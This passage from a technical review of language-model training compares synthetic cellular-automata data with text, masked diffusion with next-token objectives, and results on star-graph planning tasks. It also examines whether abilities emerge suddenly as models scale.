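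Extra training can't explain the gain Yamaguchi and colleagues found. Their control replaced the brackets with the same number of tokens of text, and training on brackets first still gave better results in 10 of the 12 combinations, by about a point on average. But they used one initialisation throughout, as Stern and colleagues point out. They also reset the optimiser between the two stages of the control, which cleared the running averages that guide each change to the weights. Stern and colleagues found that this reset makes a text-first model worse, so the control may have been too easy to beat. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter comparison with smaller embeddings and no reset would show how much of the gain remains.

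### How simple rules can make useful data

Whether or not automata turn out to be much use for language models, it may seem odd that they could teach a model anything. Apart from a small amount of randomness, a short rule and a starting grid determine everything in an automaton sequence. In classical information theory, running a fixed procedure on data can't add information, so a million steps of the Game of Life contain no more information than the rule and the first grid.

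Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power, who can run the rule. An observer with less power can't run it for long enough and has to look for regularities in the results. In the Game of Life, for example, a pattern of five live cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer who knows this can predict that an undisturbed glider will be ten cells further along after 40 steps, without working out the steps in between. This observer has learned something that nobody put into the program, since gliders aren't part of the rule.

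To measure how much there is to learn, Finzi and colleagues imagine describing the data in the shortest possible way, using a model that must run within a given amount of computation:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to encode the data with its help

Epiplexity is the first term when the model is chosen to minimize the total. It measures the structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The second term measures whatever still looks random to the learner. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity because no practical learner can find a pattern in it, even though the generator is a short program.

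Training gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on token t − final loss)

Suppose a model's loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a triangle, ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, so the model has absorbed about 3 million bits of structure. With random digits the loss never falls, and with a single repeated digit it falls to zero almost at once, so in both cases the area is close to zero. Data score highly when a model keeps improving on them for a long time.

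This explains how a simple rule can generate data worth learning from, and Lee and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect their automata to help. But the glider argument only partly fits their sequences. Their model sees every step, so once it has inferred the rule, it only needs to apply that rule once to get the next grid. Larger patterns would matter more if the sequences skipped steps. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. Automata data could have high epiplexity and still teach a language model nothing it wouldn't soon learn from text.

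### Is human text special?

The experiments with little text count against the strong cultural claim. In these experiments, pre-training on automata improved the prediction of English even when the text-only model had its best initialisation, so part of what a model needs for English can come from grids of digits. Lee and colleagues also tested how well a model trained only on automata predicted web pages, after renumbering the pages' tokens so that the model could process them. As the model trained on automata, its loss on the pages fell slightly at first and later rose again.

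Stern and colleagues' results are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that structure is nearly all that matters. If it were, replacing a small share of the text with automata should have done no harm, but it did. The simplest reading is that text has the kind of structure that automata have, and also contains facts, vocabulary and worked methods. A model trained on a billion tokens of text learns that structure from the text itself. Olmo 3 was trained on thousands of times more text than that, so a short period of training on automata would probably have added very little.

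That makes human text the better material, but not because only people could have produced what models learn from it. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all of pretraining on synthetic data and then teach models the meanings of words from a small, carefully chosen body of text. Nobody has tested that plan at scale. In the closest experiment, Stern and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text and found that rereading the text was a better use of computation than training on automata, but they never gave automata more than a tenth of the computation.

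## The same data under a different training objective

Almost every model discussed so far learned by predicting the next token, whether its data came from web pages, old newspapers, genomes or cellular automata. Researchers test how much depends on that objective by training masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens, on the same data.

### Learning to fill gaps

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training works. For each passage, the software draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The model then gives probabilities for all the hidden tokens at once, using the visible tokens on either side. It has only a word or two to restore when r is near 0, and almost no visible text to work from when r is near 1. The loss is the usual negative log probability, summed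 over the hidden tokens and divided by r so that passages with few gaps count as much as passages with many. To write a text, the model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over many rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it gives the highest probability.

A text of only two tokens, A and B, is enough to show how this loss relates to the next-token loss. The software hides both tokens with probability r², and hides only A, or only B, with probability r(1 − r). Let L(A) be the loss on A when B is hidden too, and L(A|B) the loss on A when B is visible. Dividing by r and averaging over all values of r gives

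loss = ½[L(A) + L(B)] + ½[L(A|B) + L(B|A)]

= ½[L(A) + L(B|A)] + ½[L(B) + L(A|B)]

In the last line, L(A) + L(B|A) is the loss from predicting A and then B, as a next-token model does, and L(B) + L(A|B) is the loss from predicting B first. For longer texts, the loss is also an average over every order of the tokens.

A perfect learner would have the same total loss whatever order it predicted the tokens in, because the probabilities always multiply to the probability of the whole text. For real models, some orders are much harder than others. In Yudkowsky's example, the text gives a product before its prime factors. A model that saw the factors first would only have to multiply them. A masked diffusion model is trained on both orders.

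Suppose a model has a loss of 7 bits when it predicts our two tokens from left to right and 9 bits from right to left. Its training loss is the average, 8 bits. If it tossed a coin to choose the order, it would produce the text with probability ½(2⁻⁷ + 2⁻⁹), which corresponds to a loss of 7.68 bits. The training loss is an upper bound on this true loss, so it slightly understates how well the model predicts.

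A masked diffusion model also predicts tokens and learns from a cross-entropy loss, so comparing it with a next-token model tests the value of left-to-right order rather than the value of prediction itself.

### What a random order costs

In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the independent researcher Vicentino (2026) trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, for 20,000 steps each on the same type of chip. The runs took 108 and 113 minutes. The next-token model's loss on unseen stories was lowest at step 14,000, during its fifth pass through the data, and then rose, which suggests that it had begun to memorise the training stories. The diffusion model improved more slowly but was still improving when training ended, after about six and a half passes.

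The experiment can't show which model predicted better, because the two losses measure different things. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino ran each model only once and didn't test either on any task. The models differed most strikingly in how their stories began. Of the next-token model's 1,000 samples, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3% had a five-word opening that no other sample shared, compared with 93% for the diffusion model. Some of this variety may be a fault, since "Once upon a time" is the most common opening in the training stories, and one diffusion sample began mid-conversation before reaching "Once upon a time". The sampling settings also differed, and only the diffusion model's included a penalty for repetition.

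Comparing the two objectives on equal terms takes far more runs. A widely quoted earlier study found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much computation as next-token training to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this. Using an upper bound on the diffusion models' loss, they got a similar figure, 17.8. They then scored the same models in the order the models use to write, with the most confident prediction first. This let them calculate the loss exactly, and the figure fell to 12.8.

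They also tested block diffusion, a compromise that most large diffusion models now use. The model writes short blocks from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block in any order. With a block size of one, it would be a next-token model. The table shows how much computation each version needed to match a next-token model. In the split version, one part of the network reads the finished text and another fills in the current block.

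| Block size | Ordinary network | Split network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 times | – |
| 32 tokens | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 tokens | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 tokens | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The closer a model came to working from left to right, the less computation it needed. This held even for the ordinary network, where training on blocks roughly doubles the computation per step. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. This is probably because people write and read in that order.

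The models that predicted in random orders didn't seem to lack any particular ability. On eight standard tests, including HellaSwag, the models' ranking by accuracy matched their ranking by loss at the three largest budgets, with the next-token model first. A diffusion model that predicted text better also answered questions better, as the predictive explanation suggests it would. But Wang and colleagues used a single random seed, and they had to drop three other tests because the models were so small that their scores couldn't be distinguished from chance or noise.

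### When text is scarce

These comparisons of computation assume plentiful text. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked what happens when text is scarce and a model has to read it many times. They trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes.

After one pass through 100 million tokens, the next-token model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. (These losses use natural logarithms, so they are about 30% smaller than in bits.) With more passes, the diffusion model moved ahead. The best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50 passes and then began to overfit, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and showed no sign of overfitting. Since the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the loss, the diffusion model's true lead is probably larger. The team estimates that repeating text is almost as good as adding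 new text for about 4 passes with next-token training and about 100 with masked diffusion.

The lower loss led to better test scores. The table compares the best model of each kind trained on 500 million tokens of text. The diffusion model had 2.3 billion parameters and went through the text 130 times.

| Test | Guessing | Next-token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 25% | 67.8% | 79.1% |
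| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0% | 15.1% | 22.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 43.8% | 45.9% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 67.0% | 64.8% |

To find out why diffusion gained more from repetition, the team tried to give next-token models the same advantage. Hiding some input tokens didn't help, and neither did randomly switching off part of the attention. Training the models on the same passages with their tokens in several fixed orders did help. The loss fell with each increase in the number of orders, and with 16 it came close to the diffusion model's. So the benefit comes from having to predict each passage in many different ways, which makes the passage harder to memorise. A next-token model can also benefit if it is trained on orders other than left to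 right.

The finding matters less to developers with trillions of tokens. Diffusion overtakes next-token training at an amount of computation that grows with the amount of text to the power of 2.174, so twice as much text requires about 4.5 times as much computation. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, the team's formula gives about 10³⁰ operations, roughly half a million times what the largest Evo 2 model took to train. This figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The savings that Wang and colleagues found would lower it, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

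### Copying from either side

Test scores don't show whether the two kinds of model work the same way inside. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, examined this for in-context copying, the function of the induction heads that Evo 2 may also rely on. They trained tiny transformers with one to three layers, half with next-token prediction and half with masked diffusion, all on the same educational web pages. They then measured how much repeating a random sequence raised the probability the models assigned to the right token.

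Both kinds of model learned to copy, and both needed the two layers that induction heads require. In the diffusion models, the first layer records the token after each position as well as the one before it, so the second layer can match neighbours on both sides. These models copied almost equally well from earlier and later text.

With two layers, the repetition typically multiplied the next-token model's probability for the right token by about 32. The factor for the diffusion model was about 9 when it could see only the neighbours to the left of the gap, and about 80 when it could see both sides. The diffusion model was worse at copying when it had the same information as the next-token model, and did better only because it could see more. In-context copying doesn't depend on next-token prediction, as the protein models of Pomerants and colleagues had already suggested. But copying is the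 simplest kind of in-context learning, and these models were too small to test the more interesting kinds.

### LLaDA, Mercury 3 and DiffusionGemma

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, was the first large masked diffusion model to attract wide attention. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe its results as similar to those of LLaMA3-8B, Meta's next-token model of the same size, both before and after training to follow instructions. Vicentino points out that the two models learned from different text with different amounts of computation. Their similar scores therefore show that masked diffusion can produce a capable model, but not how the two objectives compare.

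Mercury 3 is the strongest diffusion model of 2026, according to its maker, Inception. The company's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, cheaper models of OpenAI and Anthropic, while writing more than 1,000 tokens per second. It is more than 40 times the size of Inception's first model. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are not the most capable next-token models, and outsiders don't know what text they were trained on, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective either. It does show that a language model can be useful without learning to write from left to right.

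Google's DiffusionGemma, by contrast, began as a finished next-token model, Gemma 4. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how the team retrained Gemma 4 to fill in blocks of 256 tokens, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. The converted model can still handle images and long texts and reason before it answers. It can also still write one token at a time, with only a small loss of quality. What Gemma 4 had learned from next-token prediction evidently didn't depend on writing one token at a time. But because DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4, it can't show whether diffusion training would have taught the same things from the start.

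Theory gives no reason to expect that one objective makes some abilities impossible. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealised diffusion model can solve every problem that a transformer can solve by writing out its reasoning step by step. The diffusion model can also be faster on problems that split into independent parts. In one arithmetic example, it needs three rounds, while step-by-step writing needs eleven. The proofs show what a model could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights.

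### A star with five arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with an easily described solution that next-token training fails to find. Each problem uses a star-shaped graph, such as one with node 17 at the centre and five arms of four numbered nodes each. One arm might run outwards through 42, 8 and 63 to 5, and another through 90, 31 and 77 to 24. The model receives the star as a list of its 20 links in random order, each with the inner node first, such as "8 63", "17 90" and "63 5". The prompt ends with the centre and a goal, here 17 and 5, and the model has to write the path between them: 17, 42, 8, 63, 5.

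The only real choice is the first step away from the centre. Five links lead out from 17, and nothing about 42 itself marks it as the right one. The easy solution is to work backwards from the goal, 5. The only link into 5 comes from 63, the only link into 63 comes from 8, and the link into 8 comes from 42. A model that works this out internally can then write the path in the right order.

Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token of a training text from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own guesses. To predict 63, for example, it sees 17, 42 and 8. It only has to find the link that begins with 8 and copy the other number, so it can predict every node after 42 without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

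They trained three models on 200,000 such stars, always with new random numbers, and tested them on new stars of the same shape. A small transformer and a Mamba model started from random weights, while the third model, GPT-2 Large, had already been trained on web text. The table shows how often each model wrote the whole path correctly.

| Model | Normal answer | Reversed answer | Earlier nodes hidden |
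|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

With normal answers, all three chose the right arm about one time in five, no better than guessing. On stars with two arms, accuracy was about 49%. Mamba had also differed little from a transformer on ordinary text. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, so they had learned only the cheat.

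#### Why the first step is hard to learn

Branwen's argument that training forces a model to understand concerns skills that barely affect the loss, such as choosing the right pronoun. Here the effect is large, because a model that guesses among five arms loses log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits on every answer. The model has no other errors to correct, yet it still doesn't find the solution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan think this is because a partly correct method doesn't improve the model's predictions. To get from 5 back to 42, a model needs three correct lookups in a row. If it could perform any of ten operations at each step, there would be 1,000 combinations, and if only one of them identified the right arm, training would provide no signal that the model was getting closer. The later nodes of the path could have provided that signal, since 63 is the result of the first lookup and 8 of the second. But once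 the model can predict those nodes by copying, predicting them no longer trains it to work backwards.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, it still scored 18.9%. This supports the account that the cheat removes the help the other nodes would have given, rather than pushing the model towards a wrong first node. The argument about combinations is less secure, because it assumes that the model searches for each lookup separately. The two researchers acknowledge that a model that happened to repeat one operation at every step would have only ten possibilities to try.

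#### Two changes that help

Reversing the answer makes the task easy. The model now has to write 5, 63, 8, 42, 17, and each node is one lookup away from the node before it. The stars and the next-token loss are unchanged, but the model never has to choose among five arms.

The alternative is to keep the normal order and hide the earlier nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of links and the goal. This is a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from the same point instead of one. The model can't find each node by looking up the link from the previous one, because the previous one is hidden. The easiest node to work out is 63, which is next to the goal, and the model can then work back along the arm. GPT-2 Large did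 learn the later nodes before the earlier ones. The two models without pretraining never fit even the training examples, so hiding the earlier nodes removes the shortcut but can leave a task that is too hard to learn.

Later versions of multi-token prediction have also had mixed results. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict four tokens at once failed on stars with five arms of this length. A model given the easier extra task of ranking tokens by how soon they would appear got every path right. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), GPT-2 Large solved several kinds of star after it was retrained with extra tokens that predict further ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined the inside of a small transformer that predicts two tokens at once and found that it reasons backwards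 from the goal. A larger one did the same on five-armed stars.

Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next token, according to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). The paper trains the model to predict its own next internal state rather than extra tokens. The model solved nearly 100% of the star-graph problems without getting worse at next-token prediction.

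### Next-token models can learn it after all

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) left open whether next-token training could ever solve the task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) answered this question by training next-token and masked diffusion models with nearly the same architecture on up to 50 million stars, without repeating any. Both models learned to write the paths perfectly.

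Part of the reason was a change in what the loss covered. Bachmann and Nagarajan had trained their models to predict only the answer. Trainin and colleagues also trained theirs to predict the list of links, and the next-token models then learned much faster. In ordinary pretraining, the loss also covers the whole text. The original experiment therefore made learning harder than pretraining does in this respect, and "can't learn" was too strong a conclusion.

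The next-token models still needed far more examples, and the gap widened quickly as the stars grew. Diffusion models can fill in the path in any order, and they filled it in from the goal to the centre. On a star with a junction at each end, they began in the middle and worked outwards. Their accuracy rose in one jump during training, while the next-token models' accuracy rose in two. The first jump came at the same point as the diffusion models' jump, presumably when both had learned to look up one link. The next-token models then took a long time to learn to chain the lookups.

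To test whether the order was responsible, Trainin and colleagues removed the diffusion models' advantage in three separate tests. One reversed the answer, so that next-token models could also start at the goal. Another asked for only the first node, so that diffusion models couldn't write down the nodes behind it. The third revealed the first node, so that neither kind of model had to choose an arm. In each test, the two kinds of model needed about the same number of examples. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found an order that let them solve the task without learning to look ahead.

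They also don't always find it. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), some runs of masked diffusion on five-armed stars succeeded and others stalled. Writing in blocks could also bring the original problem back, because the model had to choose the first token of a block before filling in anything beyond it, so it guessed. Trainin and colleagues' model kept working backwards when it wrote in blocks, so the problem isn't inevitable. Still, the left-to-right order that saves so much computation on ordinary text may be wrong for a task like this.

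### From stars to sums and stories

The obvious objection is that finding a path through a star graph isn't a practical use for a language model. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they haven't shown the failure in very large models and that it may not affect ordinary text. Trainin and colleagues add that real problems are noisier and that it is often hard to tell whether one direction is easier. If every direction involves equally difficult choices, diffusion may have no advantage.

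Addition is a more familiar case. In 487 + 265 = 752, the 7 depends on a carry from the middle column, which depends on a carry from the last, so a model that writes from left to right has to work out both carries before it writes the first digit. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers on three-digit sums and found that they learned fastest when the answer was reversed, next fastest when the earlier digits were hidden, and slowest in the normal format. The order affected how many examples the models needed, as it did for Trainin and colleagues' stars.

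Stories may have a similar structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine one in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. The author had to plan the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model in training reads the betrayal first and can use it to predict the explanation. They conjecture that the model would learn to explain twists without learning to plan them, and would write arbitrary twists with contrived explanations. The same worry applies to Sutskever's detective story. Planting the right clues in chapter two is a different skill from following them, and a model may treat the clues as details that nobody could have predicted. This is speculation, and it is much harder to test on long novels than on star graphs.

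The choice of objective therefore matters most when a model can predict most of an answer from the part it has just read, and this easy prediction keeps it from learning the step that requires the skill. Trained on the same stars, GPT-2 Large reached 19% or 99% accuracy depending on the objective, so the data alone did not determine what it learned. The predictive explanation also needs a qualification, because the model failed to learn a strongly rewarded skill when it had no gradual way to learn it.

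Text that contains the hidden steps can let a model learn gradually without any change to the objective. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) proposes inserting a later part of the path into the training text before the answer, so that the model learns to state a subgoal first. A model that writes out its reasoning can do something similar by tracing the path back from the goal before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning in its tests on stars because reinforcement learning usually lets models write down their intermediate steps, and the planning is then no longer hidden. The right steps are clear for sums and stars, but novelists rarely publish their notes, so a model that learns from finished novels has to work out the planning for itself.

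## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

The jumps in accuracy on star graphs happened during single training runs. Researchers had already seen similar jumps when they compared finished models of different sizes. Those jumps were more surprising because the same models' loss falls smoothly as size increases.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the most widely used one is the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. If data are plentiful, only the middle term matters, and each tenfold increase in N divides it by the same amount. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. For the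 six smallest, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.083), so a model with ten times as many parameters had about 17% lower loss. Developers can therefore train a few small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text, but they can't tell from that estimate what the larger model will be able to do.

### Near chance, then well above it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

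The GPT-3 family shows both smooth and sudden improvement. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports scores for eight model sizes, each tested with examples of the task in the prompt. One test, TriviaQA, consists of general-knowledge questions, such as who painted "Nude Descending a Staircase". In another, RTE, the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, so guessing would score about 50%.

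| Parameters | TriviaQA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 52.3% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 48.4% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 46.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 50.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 72.9% |

TriviaQA scores rose with every increase in size. On RTE, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did no better than one about a fiftieth of its size, and the first six scores gave no reason to expect the higher scores of the two largest models.

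Arithmetic was the best-known case. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues report scores close to zero for GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters and for Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On the exam questions in MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

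### When all ten tokens must be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

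| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes more than half of the wrong tokens, but the model still gets nearly nine in ten answers wrong. The score rises by 55 points when accuracy goes from 90% to 99%, even though this removes less than one wrong token per answer. The number of test questions also matters, because a model in the first row would probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions and so would seem to lack the ability entirely.

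Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, either exactly matching the right answer or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

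The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. It also can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on longer sums. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest model got 80.4% of three-digit additions right and 9.3% of five-digit ones. With equal accuracy on every digit, the three-digit result implies about 93% per digit, which would give about 70% on five-digit sums. The model must therefore have been less accurate per digit on longer sums, perhaps because they involve more carrying or are rarer in the training text.

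All-or-nothing scoring is still often the right choice. A sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant, and a program with one wrong token may not run. A model can therefore become useful to people quite suddenly, even though its error rate has fallen steadily. The objection does make the jump much less mysterious, because a developer who tracks the error rate can see the improvement coming.

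### A threshold in the loss

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved as models grew, even while scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this improvement did not let them predict when the scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also thought Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully explain the phenomenon.

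Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K math problems in both languages. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats (3.2 bits) per token, and then began to improve.

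For MMLU and C-Eval, the team repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave the right option, which began to rise at the same loss. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

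The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 70%, with 10% for each of the others. It scores 0.12 when it is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.02. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is still guessing. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. So although a strict measure can make gradual progress look sudden, a smoothly improving score doesn't rule out a real jump in ability.

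So scoring is unlikely to explain every jump, at least on exam questions. The two math tests are weaker evidence because the team scored them only by exact match. Du and colleagues warn that the figure of 2.2 applies only to these models' text and tokens.

The results fit Branwen's view that better prediction brings new abilities, because model size mattered only through its effect on the loss. But nearly all the comparisons were between models trained on the same text, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss-to-loss curves shifted a lot when the training text changed.

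### A simple trend on 18 of 46 tasks

If abilities followed the loss in a regular way, developers could forecast them by predicting the loss and then using it to predict the score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often this works, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

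The other 61% fell into five groups, only one of which consisted of sudden jumps, or breakthroughs. In the other four, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, scores were noisy, or scores showed no visible trend. Some of the irregularity came from the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

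Even the choice of text for measuring the loss affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational questions. The RedPajama models did better when models were matched by their loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they were matched by their loss on computer code. A threshold such as Du and colleagues' may therefore hold only for models trained with one recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly notes that test scores often follow simple laws in controlled experiments but frequently depart from them when models come from different developers.

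### The luck of the starting weights

Charts of scores against size usually show one model per size, because large models are expensive to train. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers, 200 times at each size. Runs at the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The training examples had at most 35 digits, and the test examples had 40.

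At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. If the shares at three sizes were 30%, 50% and 70%, a researcher who trained one model of each size would have about a 49% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to lasting success, at the second or third size, even though the share rises by only 20 percentage points at each step.

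The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. So strict scoring alone doesn't explain the difference between the runs. There was also a real threshold in size, since highly successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, though most runs didn't succeed until the models were much larger.

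To study a larger model without training it from scratch 80 times, the team took Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, reset a small part of its weights to random values and continued its training on news articles mixed with MMLU practice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored at least about 25%, the level of guessing. With a model three times the size, every run reached that level with only 10% practice questions. More relevant data and more parameters therefore had much the same effect, although most runs learned how to give a valid answer rather than the subjects being tested.

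### Rare skills and smooth averages

Michaud and colleagues propose an explanation for how the same data can produce both smooth loss and sudden abilities. Their quantization model assumes that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a language model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a language model learns the most useful first. How often the kth most useful quantum is needed follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

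If α = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k², and the first skill accounts for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the fifteenth for 0.27%. Suppose the loss on a prediction is 5 bits if the model lacks the required skill and 1 bit if the model has it. The average loss is then 1 bit plus 4 bits times the share of predictions that require a skill the model hasn't learned.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss where skill 15 is needed | Loss where skill 30 is needed |
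|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1 | 5 |
| 40 | 1.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 |

Each time the number of learned skills doubles, the gap between the average loss and its minimum of 1 bit roughly halves. Learning skill 15 lowers the average loss by about 0.01 bits, which would be invisible on a chart, but on a test of that skill alone, the probability of the right token rises from 1/32 to 1/2. In this example, the jump comes at an average loss of about 1.16 bits, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. This would explain a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found.

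More generally, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this part of the loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent. As models grow, scores jump on a test that requires a single skill or several of similar frequency, but improve gradually on one that requires skills ranging from common to rare.

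Michaud and colleagues built a data set from 500 versions of a puzzle, some much more common than others. Each input had 100 bits, and the network had to output whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd. Each version used a different set of three bits. Networks learned each version suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

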